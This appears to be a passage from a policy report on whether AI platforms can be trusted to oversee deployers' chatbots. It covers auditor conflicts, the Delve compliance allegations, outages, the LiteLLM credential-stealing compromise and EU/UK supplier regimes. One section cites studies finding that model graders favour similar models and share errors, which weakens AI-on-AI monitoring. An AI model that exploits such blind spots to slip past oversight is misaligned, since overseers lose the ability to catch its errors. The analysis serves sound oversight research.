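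In 2015 Standard & Poor's, one of the largest agencies, agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over its ratings, so *L* was eventually substantial. *R* was much smaller than the scale of the failure would suggest, because issuers and investors had few alternatives. A platform would be protected from its own mistakes in the same way if its customers couldn't easily move their chatbots and agents elsewhere.

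A bank's consultant can have a similar conflict. The British bank Standard Chartered hired Promontory Financial Group, a consultancy founded by a former US banking regulator, to review its dealings with Iran and other countries under US sanctions, and regulators relied on the reports. In August 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services concluded that Promontory had sometimes softened its reports or left out awkward findings at the request of the bank or its lawyers.

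Promontory disputed this at first. Two weeks later it agreed to pay $15 million and to refrain for six months from new work that required the department's confidential information. It acknowledged that some of its work had not met the department's current requirements for consultants. The penalty was little more than a quarter of the roughly $54 million it had earned from the bank. IBM bought the company the following year, which suggests that the damage to its reputation was limited. But one case can't show how often consultants soften their findings.

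*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report the results to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept the old system. For the other group, they made four changes:

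- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had other engineers repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had independent engineers check, they found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so auditors seem to have known which result their clients needed.

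Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. The false reports therefore came mostly from how auditors were chosen and paid, not from a lack of skill or a few dishonest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest average effect that came mainly from the worst polluters.

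The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The new fee was also higher than the usual one, which made careful work more affordable. The result is also harder to apply to AI, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a chatbot treated a borrower fairly. The trial still gives a good reason to doubt favourable reports from an overseer if its customers choose and pay it and nobody repeats any of its checks.

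### The Delve affair

Delve sells software meant to help companies prove they protect data properly. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. Large US companies commonly ask their software suppliers for one. Delve promised to use AI to prepare customers in days. It quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

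In March 2026 an anonymous author writing as an employee of one of Delve's customers accused the company of faking compliance (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The accusation drew on that customer's experience, information from other customers, and a leaked spreadsheet with links to audit reports. Delve allegedly supplied ready-made evidence of tests and board meetings that never took place, and wrote the conclusions that auditors were supposed to reach themselves.

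IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises an analysis of the leaked material. The analysis found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusion was the same in all 259 reports of the more demanding kind, which cover how controls worked over a period of time, and it included a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denied the accusations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the company's chief executive, said that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Kaushik also admitted that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. The table lists the main disputes and the steps Delve says it has taken.

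| Issue | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply | Steps Delve announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reports | Delve generated the same report for every client | Standard controls and auditors' templates make overlap normal | It stopped automation that interacts with audits |
| Evidence | Customers could accept invented records with a click | The records were templates, meant as starting points | It promised to label templates more clearly |
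| Auditors | A few firms approved reports without real checks | Auditors were independent, and customers could choose their own | It removed some firms and offered free repeat audits |

Delve's *Response to misleading claims* reasonably argues that firms using the same set of controls will have similar reports, and a copied template can spread the same typing error without fraud. Templates are a weaker explanation for identical conclusions about different companies, especially if those conclusions were written before the evidence existed, as DeepDelver alleges. The claim that records were stolen doesn't refute the allegations either, because stolen records can be genuine.

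Several consequences for Delve are well established. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that customers including Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival services. According to a report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, a lawsuit over a data breach at the AI training company Mercor names as defendants both Delve and a former Delve client, the maker of the AI gateway LiteLLM.

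WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* dates a class action against Delve to April 21, 2026. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, and its headline states the accusations as fact. None of these accounts reports a court or regulator finding that Delve fabricated evidence, so the central allegation remains unproven.

The accounting profession also responded to the wider risk with guidance for accountants who review other firms' audits, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Under the guidance, which isn't a finding about Delve, an auditor's SOC 2 work doesn't meet professional standards if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients because nobody adapted them to each client's risks.

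The affair doesn't fit well with the theory that reputation keeps gatekeepers honest. Suppose Delve had 500 customers paying $6,000 each, or $3 million a year, and risked its whole $300 million valuation. Even at a *p* of 5%, the expected loss from faking reports would be $15 million, so faking shouldn't have been worthwhile. If the allegations are true, the founders may have thought discovery was much less likely than that. They may also have believed that the company would never have been worth $300 million without shortcuts. A young firm that owes its reputation to its speed has less reason to protect that reputation by slowing down.

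DeepDelver's account of the sale shows that customers contributed to the pressure. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the firm said it was considering a competitor, and it added a second certification and a security test. The firm then adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. It wanted the report to win business, so it had little reason to complain that the report was too easy to get. A lender that buys guardrails mainly to satisfy its own investors or business partners may be equally content with a filter that rarely finds anything.

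### Why a platform's interests conflict

An auditor sells audits, but a platform earns most of its money from the use of models, and its filters may cost extra or come free. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on models and $20,000 on filters. If a stricter setting kept 3% of requests from reaching the model, the platform would lose about $30,000 in model fees, more than it earns from the filters. Andersen was in a similar position with Enron, which paid it more for other services than for audits. Langenbucher also describes the pressure to please a client as especially acute where a gatekeeper's fees come from consulting.

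A platform's stake in a developer can create a larger conflict of interest. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake then worth around $135 billion. If Microsoft found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model and expected the news to lower the stake's value by 1%, reporting the flaw would cost it about $1.35 billion. At a *p* of 5%, Microsoft would have a financial reason to report only if hiding the flaw put more than about $27 billion at risk.

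The stake can also give Microsoft a reason to report a flaw, because a cover-up could damage OpenAI more than the flaw itself. But in this example, the stake alone would make reporting the more profitable choice only if discovery of a cover-up reduced the stake's value by a fifth. The example shows that an investment can be worth far more to a platform than any customer's business, and so can have more influence on what the platform reports. It doesn't suggest that Microsoft has hidden anything.

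Platforms and developers also help write the standards that apply to them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices for advanced models, and Amazon joined the following year. Their involvement helps because their engineers know which checks are possible and what attacks look like. But a standard that required only that deployers have a content filter would suit every large platform, no matter how much its filter missed.

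Such a standard would be even more harmful if a law relied on it. The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued that credit rating agencies sold "regulatory licences", because issuers needed a rating to get favourable treatment under the rules. If regulators accepted a platform's certificate as proof of oversight, deployers would have to buy it even if they thought it meant nothing. The platform could then do poor work without losing many sales, which would reduce *R*.

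Customers can capture a platform's oversight without bribery or dishonesty. Suppose a platform's largest customers complain about false alarms, and the product team loosens the default setting. Complaints fall, and managers count this as an improvement. A rival that keeps its stricter setting loses some customers and then loosens it too. Borrowers who received bad advice aren't part of the discussion, because they aren't the platform's customers and may not know it exists. After a few years the looser setting is normal practice, and the platform's experts sincerely recommend it to a committee writing a standard.

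Kruck describes a similar effect on regulators, who come to see relying on an intermediary as more normal and legitimate the longer they do it. A regulator that had never tested filters itself would struggle to tell whether the platform's recommended setting was sensible or merely popular.

### When strictness pays

Platforms nevertheless have good reason to be strict with customers who cost them money. The operators who used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities were harming Anthropic's business, and anyone who pays with a stolen card or uses a stolen access key may leave the platform to cover the charges. For such customers *M* is close to zero or negative, so the platform would want to remove them even if nobody else found out about them.

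Reputation matters most in cases that attract publicity. In January 2021, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS suspended the social network Parler. AWS said that over the previous weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler couldn't deal with them properly. Parler went offline, and a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Microsoft disabled some services for Israel's defence ministry, a far more powerful customer, after *The Guardian* reported on mass surveillance.

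In both cases the platform gave up revenue and risked a public fight with its customer. But AWS knew about Parler's violent posts before the attack on the Capitol, and Microsoft's first review led to no action. Publicity seems to have prompted both platforms to act, although AWS could also argue that the attack showed the posts were more dangerous than they had seemed. If publicity was the reason, a platform's concern for its reputation protects people best when journalists, employees or campaigners can find out what its customers are doing, and few of them are likely to investigate a wrong late fee.

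The reaction of Delve's customers also gives the theory some support. Several announced their departure soon after the accusations, before any court had considered them. They could leave because rival services were available, whereas issuers unhappy with the rating agencies had few alternatives. The fear of losing customers should restrain a platform more if its customers can switch quickly.

Large buyers can also give a platform more reason to be strict by demanding evidence. IANS advises companies to ask a compliance vendor what its auditor can access and at what stage, and to pick five to ten security controls at random and check that there is current evidence for each. A bank could similarly test a platform's guardrails by sending its own messages through them and comparing the results with the platform's claims. This would raise *p* for that platform, since a weak filter would probably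 fail the test before the bank signed the contract.

Small customers may benefit from such tests without paying for them. If a large bank threatened to leave because a filter missed too many payment scams, the platform would probably improve the filter for everyone, including the lender. The lender would still have to test its chatbot against its own hardship policy, since no bank would do that for it.

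## What happens when many deployers depend on the same platform?

When a platform improves a filter for one large bank, its other customers usually get the improvement too, but the platform's failures spread just as widely. A platform can be a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown disables or compromises everything that depends on it. It can fail in three ways. In an outage, the service stops. In a compromise, an attacker breaks in and can steal from the platform's customers. In a shared error, the service runs normally but makes the same mistake for everyone. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but a shared error could go unnoticed for years.

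### When a check takes the service down

On June 12, 2025, customers around the world lost access to more than 50 Google Cloud services, including Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, as BTW Media reported. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether requests comply with rules such as usage limits. According to Google's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to the rules contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed everywhere because it couldn't handle the blanks.

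Google had rolled out the faulty code one region at a time, which is a standard precaution. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of rule change arrived, so the gradual rollout didn't reveal the problem. A platform that tests new filter software carefully could make the same mistake if it then sends new filter settings to every customer at once.

Google recovered by bypassing the failed check. Most regions were working again within two hours, according to the early account copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), but one took much longer, and BTW Media puts the whole outage at more than seven hours. In a later report, which the software company Ventrata copied to its own status page, Google admitted that it took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled Google's status page. Some customers' monitoring failed too because it ran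 on Google Cloud. A lender whose alerts run on the same cloud as its chatbot might first learn of an outage from a borrower.

Cloudflare had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) put the downtime at about five and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) traced the errors to the feature that distinguishes human visitors from programs. OpenAI's models may have been working, but many people couldn't reach them because a filter in front of them had broken.

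According to Cloudflare's own account, the filter kept running for customers on an older version of its software but gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked low scores therefore turned away real people and got no error message explaining why.

### Letting everything through or stopping everything

When a check breaks, it lets traffic through unexamined if it fails open and stops all traffic if it fails closed. After the June outage, Google said it would rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open". That makes sense for limits on use, since the likely result is that some customers exceed their allowance for a few hours.

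The choice is harder for a content filter. Suppose 0.1% of the messages to the lender's chatbot are harmful. If the filter fails closed, the lender turns away 999 harmless messages for every harmful one it stops. This is worthwhile only if a harmful message does about 1,000 times as much damage as leaving a harmless one unanswered, which is probably not the case when customers are asking about balances and due dates. But if the rule on repayment plans breaks, the chatbot should stop setting up plans, because a borrower can usually wait a few hours for a plan and may find it hard to get out of a wrong one. The lender can therefore let one check fail open and another fail closed.

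If attackers know that a filter fails open, they have a reason to overload it, and the share of harmful messages during the resulting outage could be far above 0.1%. The lender could limit the risk by letting questions through for only 15 minutes and then sending borrowers to its phone line. It could also log the unchecked conversations, run them through the filter afterwards, and contact anyone who had received a harmful answer.

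A lender may make this choice without realising it. For example, a programmer using Amazon's detect-only API might write a rule to block scores above 0.9 but forget to specify what happens when no score arrives. The chatbot's behaviour in an outage then depends on how the software treats a missing number. The lender can find out what would happen by disconnecting the filter from a test copy of the chatbot.

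### When the backup fails too

A lender can also arrange a second supplier, but both suppliers may fail at the same time. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the affected "compute partners". No public information confirms that the three outages had a common cause.

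Sharing even some causes of failure can greatly increase the time two suppliers are down together. Suppose each is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a shared data centre causes a fifth of each supplier's downtime, they will be down together for almost nine hours. The lender should therefore ask any backup supplier which company's computers it runs on.

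### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source AI gateway that works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions appear designed to steal credentials, including cloud access keys and database passwords.

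A gateway is an attractive target for thieves because it holds an access key for every model service it uses. If the lender's gateway serves models from three companies, a thief who breaks in can get all three keys. The same machine may also hold the keys to the lender's cloud account or customer database. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* makes this point about services that concentrate keys in one place. A thief could use the keys to run models at the lender's expense or commit fraud in its name. Deployers often adopt a gateway to avoid depending on one developer, but this makes them dependent on the gateway.

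LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Trend Micro, a security company, says PyPI blocked them about three hours after publication. Programmers and automated systems downloaded LiteLLM 3.4 million times a day. At an even pace, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, though many of these would have been of older, safe versions. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the software during a period of more than five hours to check their systems.

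The best available estimate is that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. It comes from OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry's AI-written summary doesn't explain how the organisations were counted, so the figures are only a rough guide. They also don't show how many organisations suffered a loss. When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed whether the attackers had used the stolen credentials.

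The attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. A scanner needs wide access to the systems it examines, so adding one for safety also gave attackers a way in. A researcher discovered the attack only because an error in the malicious code made computers crash. Trend Micro thinks the theft could otherwise have continued unnoticed for days or weeks.

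BerriAI, the former Delve client that makes LiteLLM, stopped all new releases while it investigated. It replaced its maintainers' credentials, named new authorised maintainers and hired Mandiant, Google's security firm, to examine how it built and published the software. It also checked earlier releases for tampering. On March 30 it published a clean version through a new release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks. It now digitally signs its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the gateway, so customers can check that an image came from LiteLLM.

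These changes make a similar attack harder, but they couldn't recover the stolen keys. Each affected customer had to find and replace every credential on the machines involved. The lender could do this much faster if it already had a list of the keys its gateway held, and it would lose less if each key had a low spending limit and gave access to only one service.

### When every filter misses the same thing

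Suppose criminals invent a new payment scam, and each of 1,000 deployers faces a 10% chance that its filter misses it. On average, 100 deployers are exposed, whether they share one filter or each has its own, but the range of likely outcomes is very different. If the filters are separate and their errors are unrelated, the number exposed will nearly always be between 70 and 130, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 9.5. If all the deployers share one filter, there is a 90% chance that none is exposed and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are, which gives a standard deviation of 300.

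Real filters are usually somewhere between these extremes. If *n* is the number of deployers, *p* the chance of a miss and *ρ* the correlation between any two deployers' misses, then:

standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that any two filters always miss the same things.

| Correlation between misses | Average number exposed | Standard deviation |
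|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 212 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times what it would be for unrelated filters. A thousand deployers could buy from dozens of vendors and still have this problem if the vendors' filters had similar weaknesses. Some products with different names may even contain the same filter, since anyone can get Llama Guard, the Meta classifier that Cloudflare has used in its gateway.

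Research suggests that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. A second good model may therefore be less useful as a check than its accuracy suggests. This isn't a reason for deployers to prefer worse models, since better ones make fewer mistakes.

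*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models grading other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves. If the lender had one model check another's advice to borrowers, the checker might approve an error because it would have made the same one.

Both studies tested general language models, so their results can't give a value of *ρ* for commercial filters. But the audit by Hartmann and colleagues gives some reason to expect overlap, because the five moderation services it covered shared weaknesses such as relying heavily on group names.

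Correlation also reduces the benefit of running two filters on the same message. If each filter misses 10% of scams and their errors are unrelated, 1% of scams will get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% will get past both, so the second filter catches less than half of the scams that the first misses. The lender would also have to deal with harmless messages that either filter wrongly flags. It can estimate the benefit of the second filter by running both on its collection of harmful cases and counting those that both miss.

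A shared filter can also block the same person repeatedly. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks messages from borrowers who mention their religion when they ask about interest. A borrower blocked by one lender can try another, but if every lender uses the same filter, the borrower will be blocked everywhere, and each lender may dismiss the borrower's complaint as an isolated case.

### One repair for everyone

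Depending on a shared platform may still be safer than the alternatives. A large platform employs specialists that a small lender couldn't afford, and it can repair a fault once for all its customers. For example, Google's customers didn't have to repair anything themselves in June 2025.

In the payment scam example, suppose the platform corrects a shared filter within a day, while deployers with separate filters take 30 days on average. With separate filters, about 100 deployers are exposed for 30 days each, or 3,000 deployer-days. With a shared filter, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 deployers are exposed for one day, or 100 deployer-days on average. The shared filter therefore leads to 30 times less exposure on average, even though it can fail for everyone at once.

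The LiteLLM case gives this argument some support. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were unaffected, while many who installed the software themselves were exposed. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected too, because it specifies the exact version of each component and doesn't rely on the compromised PyPI packages. However, a customer who never accepts automatic updates will miss urgent security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary updates for a few days but install security fixes promptly once the supplier has confirmed them.

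The average also depends on how quickly the platform learns of the fault. If nobody noticed the scam for 30 days, the shared filter would lose nearly all its advantage in the example. Large companies also don't always make repairs quickly. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on "poor patching by big tech". A rushed repair can cause a new failure, as Google's rule change did when it reached every region within seconds. A platform can reduce this risk by sending a repair to a small group of customers first, but this leaves the others exposed for longer.

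It is hard to tell from incident statistics whether suppliers are more reliable than their customers. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, writes that the EU's first annual report on technology failures at financial firms attributes a third of them to outside suppliers. If so, most failures had other causes, which may include the firms' own mistakes. But a fair comparison would have to account for how much of the work suppliers did and how many firms each failure affected.

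A lender and a regulator can reasonably disagree about a shared filter. Suppose a platform's filter has a 4% chance of missing the new scam, compared with 10% for each lender's own. Any single lender should prefer the platform's filter. But if all 1,000 lenders choose it, there is a 4% chance that all of them are exposed at the same time, which would almost never happen with separate filters. A regulator may worry more about this than about more frequent failures at individual lenders, because borrowers couldn't turn to an unaffected lender and police would face 1,000 cases at once.

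### How the EU and UK supervise critical suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to supervise shared suppliers directly. Many supervisors in the EBA's survey were already concerned about concentration. Under DORA, the three EU financial authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first designations. The authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether firms used it for critical work, and how easily firms could replace it. These criteria resemble Kruck's two sources of dependence, essentiality and substitutability. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

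The authorities published their list of 19 companies on November 18, 2025, the day of Cloudflare's outage. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM and Orange, among others.

For each critical supplier, one authority acts as lead overseer. It can request information, carry out inspections, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose penalties, such as when a supplier refuses to provide information. A supplier can decline to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of the service. This threat is hard to carry out because the authorities designate suppliers that many banks can't quickly replace. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party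 list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports a further concern that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

A 2023 law created a separate UK regime for suppliers known as critical third parties. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them together. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud outage in October 2025, which affected many financial firms, showed how much they relied on a few suppliers.

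| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Number of suppliers | 19 | 4 |
| Cloud companies included | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Main powers | Inspect and recommend, with penalties in some cases | Gather information, and make and enforce rules |

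UK regulators can make binding rules for these suppliers, a more direct power than the EU's recommendations. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains that suppliers must already comply with six fundamental rules. They must also communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). This duty addresses problems like Google's hour of silence in June 2025.

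Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) records that a power failure hit one of its London sites just after seven in the morning on October 20, three months after the designations. Google was still restoring customers' systems almost six hours later. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reports that the outage disrupted several financial firms and public-sector websites. The outage is a weak test of the regime, because no regime can prevent every power failure and three months was too short a time to change how Google builds its data centres. A better test will be whether the same firms stay online the next time that site fails.

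Neither regime changes the rule that financial firms remain responsible for what they outsource.

### Whether the regimes cover AI services

Neither regime had designated OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2 expected specialist AI developers to meet the EU's criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work under DORA, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. They may want the credibility with banks that supervision brings, or a chance to influence how supervision works.

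For now, supervision can depend on where a bank buys its model. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock is buying from AWS, which both the EU and the UK supervise, but neither regime covers Anthropic if the bank buys Claude from it directly. Even for AWS, the UK regime covers only systemic services to the financial sector, so whether it covers Bedrock would depend on how much financial firms relied on Bedrock.

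Coverage also depends on the kind of failure. Both regimes concern resilience, meaning that a supplier should keep its services running and secure, and recover quickly from problems. This covers outages and most compromises but not shared errors. If Bedrock's guardrail ran uninterrupted all year but missed the same payment scam at every bank, AWS could still have met a resilience standard. A supervisor could ask each bank why its own controls had missed the scam, but it might take many inquiries before anyone noticed that the banks all used the same filter.

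Open-source gateways could be missing from the process. The EU authorities start from registers of contracts, and a programmer can download LiteLLM without signing a contract. Thousands of financial firms could depend on such a gateway without it appearing in the data regulators use to decide which suppliers are critical. A bank can reduce this gap by keeping its own list of every component that handles its models' traffic or holds their keys, including free ones.

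## Which rules could make a platform's oversight dependable?

EU and UK regulators now supervise the largest cloud companies for resilience, but no regulator routinely tests whether the filters those companies sell work. Academics, lawmakers and companies have proposed rules that would partly close this gap. Most would strengthen one or two of the five conditions, and several would add costs that small platforms can't easily afford.

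### Error rates from independent tests

Lawmakers could require platforms to publish error rates measured by an outside laboratory. The laboratory would open an ordinary customer account, send messages the platform had never seen, and report recall and the false-positive rate for each kind of harm and each language. It would also record which settings and release it tested. This would help meet the capability condition. It would also help with accountability, because customers and courts could hold the platform to a figure it hadn't produced itself.

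Buyers need a common test, because two vendors' comparisons gave very different recall figures for Microsoft's checks. A test with 1,000 harmful cases in each category would be enough to tell a filter that misses 10% of scams from one that misses 20%. At that size, a measured recall of 90% would put the true figure for similar messages between about 88% and 92%.

Platforms might train their filters to pass the test, so the laboratory would have to keep its cases secret and replace them often. Frequent releases are a harder problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. But Tuteliq released new versions of its filter almost daily, so quarterly results could be dozens of releases out of date. If platforms had to announce each release, the laboratory could rerun its cases automatically,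 though the lender would still need its own tests.

### Public methods and short certificates

Langenbucher's proposals cover a wider group of "AI gatekeepers", including audit firms, start-ups and publicly accredited bodies that judge whether a company's AI complies with the law. Langenbucher wants them to publish their testing methods and standards in general terms and to issue a short certificate or score for each client, explaining what they tested without revealing how the client met the requirements. The lender's business partners could then learn that an assessor had compared 500 of the chatbot's answers with loan records, without seeing the lender's credit policy.

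Publishing assessment methods would make assessors more accountable, because outsiders could criticise a weak method before it did much harm. Assessors may object that their methods are trade secrets and that rivals would copy them. Publication could also entrench standards before they are mature. Langenbucher accepts these drawbacks because reputation can't restrain an assessor whose failures nobody can see. The Delve affair gives this argument some support, since outsiders could compare hundreds of audit reports only after somebody leaked them.

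However, *Poly-Guard* found that the same filter can do far better in some categories than in others, so a single score could hide weak results. A useful certificate would therefore give a separate result for each kind of harm.

### Accreditation and independence

Langenbucher would also require assessors to meet standards of competence and independence before they start work. The proposal follows the example of the EU's notified bodies, organisations that governments accredit and monitor to assess products. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its staff can't have helped design or market the system, and it can't sell consultancy that might compromise its judgement.

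By that standard, AWS couldn't certify the lender's chatbot, because it sells the lender the model and the guardrail. A platform could still supply evidence to an independent assessor.

New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Langenbucher notes that the auditor needs no licence. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the US government license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

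Accreditation doesn't guarantee a thorough inspection. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, an accredited German body, was responsible for assessing the company. One plaintiff argued that the company's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that accredited bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine individual implants or read business records. EU rules now require unannounced visits. Accreditation rules for AI assessors would similarly have to specify the checks, for example by requiring assessors to send test messages without warning and compare a sample of transcripts with customers' accounts.

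Few companies have to use an accredited assessor. The AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves and requires a notified body only for some biometric systems. Deployers never deal with a notified body directly. A credit agent could therefore reach the lender's borrowers without any outside examination.

### The case against strict liability

Some legal scholars would rather make gatekeepers pay for harm they fail to prevent, even if they were careful. In theory, this strict liability would give gatekeepers the best incentive to find the right level of care. It would raise *L*, the damages in the gatekeeper's calculation, and victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

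Langenbucher thinks it would work badly for AI. Auditors know what accounting rules require, but experts still disagree about what makes a model fair or explainable, so an assessor can't predict what a court will call a mistake and an insurer can't easily price the risk. Even for breast implants, German courts cleared TÜV Rheinland while French courts held it liable for the same conduct. Assessors also see only part of a system, but the public may read their certificate as approval of the whole.

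Langenbucher expects that assessors facing strict liability would demand too many precautions. A platform would have a similar incentive. Suppose it owed $1,000 for every harmful message its filter missed and nothing for harmless messages it blocked. A stricter setting that caught 100 more harmful messages would save the platform $100,000, even if it also blocked ordinary questions from 50,000 borrowers.

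These objections are weaker when a failure is easy to define. If AWS promised to run a guardrail on every message and the guardrail was off for a week, a court could find a breach without having to decide what counts as fair. Lawmakers could stop platforms from capping their liability for such failures at a year's fees without making them liable for every answer a chatbot gives.

### Auditors whom the client doesn't choose

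An accredited auditor may still want to please the client who pays. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them. A regulator could apply the same idea to platforms, mainly to protect testers' independence, by assigning an accredited tester at random, paying the tester from a common fund, and having a second tester repeat some of the work.

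The repeat checks needn't cover much. If an auditor falsified five results and a second team repeated a random fifth of all results, the team would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the five. For a chatbot, the team should start with answers that are definitely right or wrong, such as balances and fees.

Platforms can object that few people are qualified to test advanced AI, so a random choice might send them someone unqualified. The regulator could draw at random from a list of specialists and keep the same tester for several years to allow time to learn the system. If the list contained only two or three firms, though, each would probably be a past or future supplier to the platform.

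### Audits in Illinois and under the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but lets them choose the auditor. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the California and New York laws only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work.

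The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. These are useful protections, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different firm the next year.

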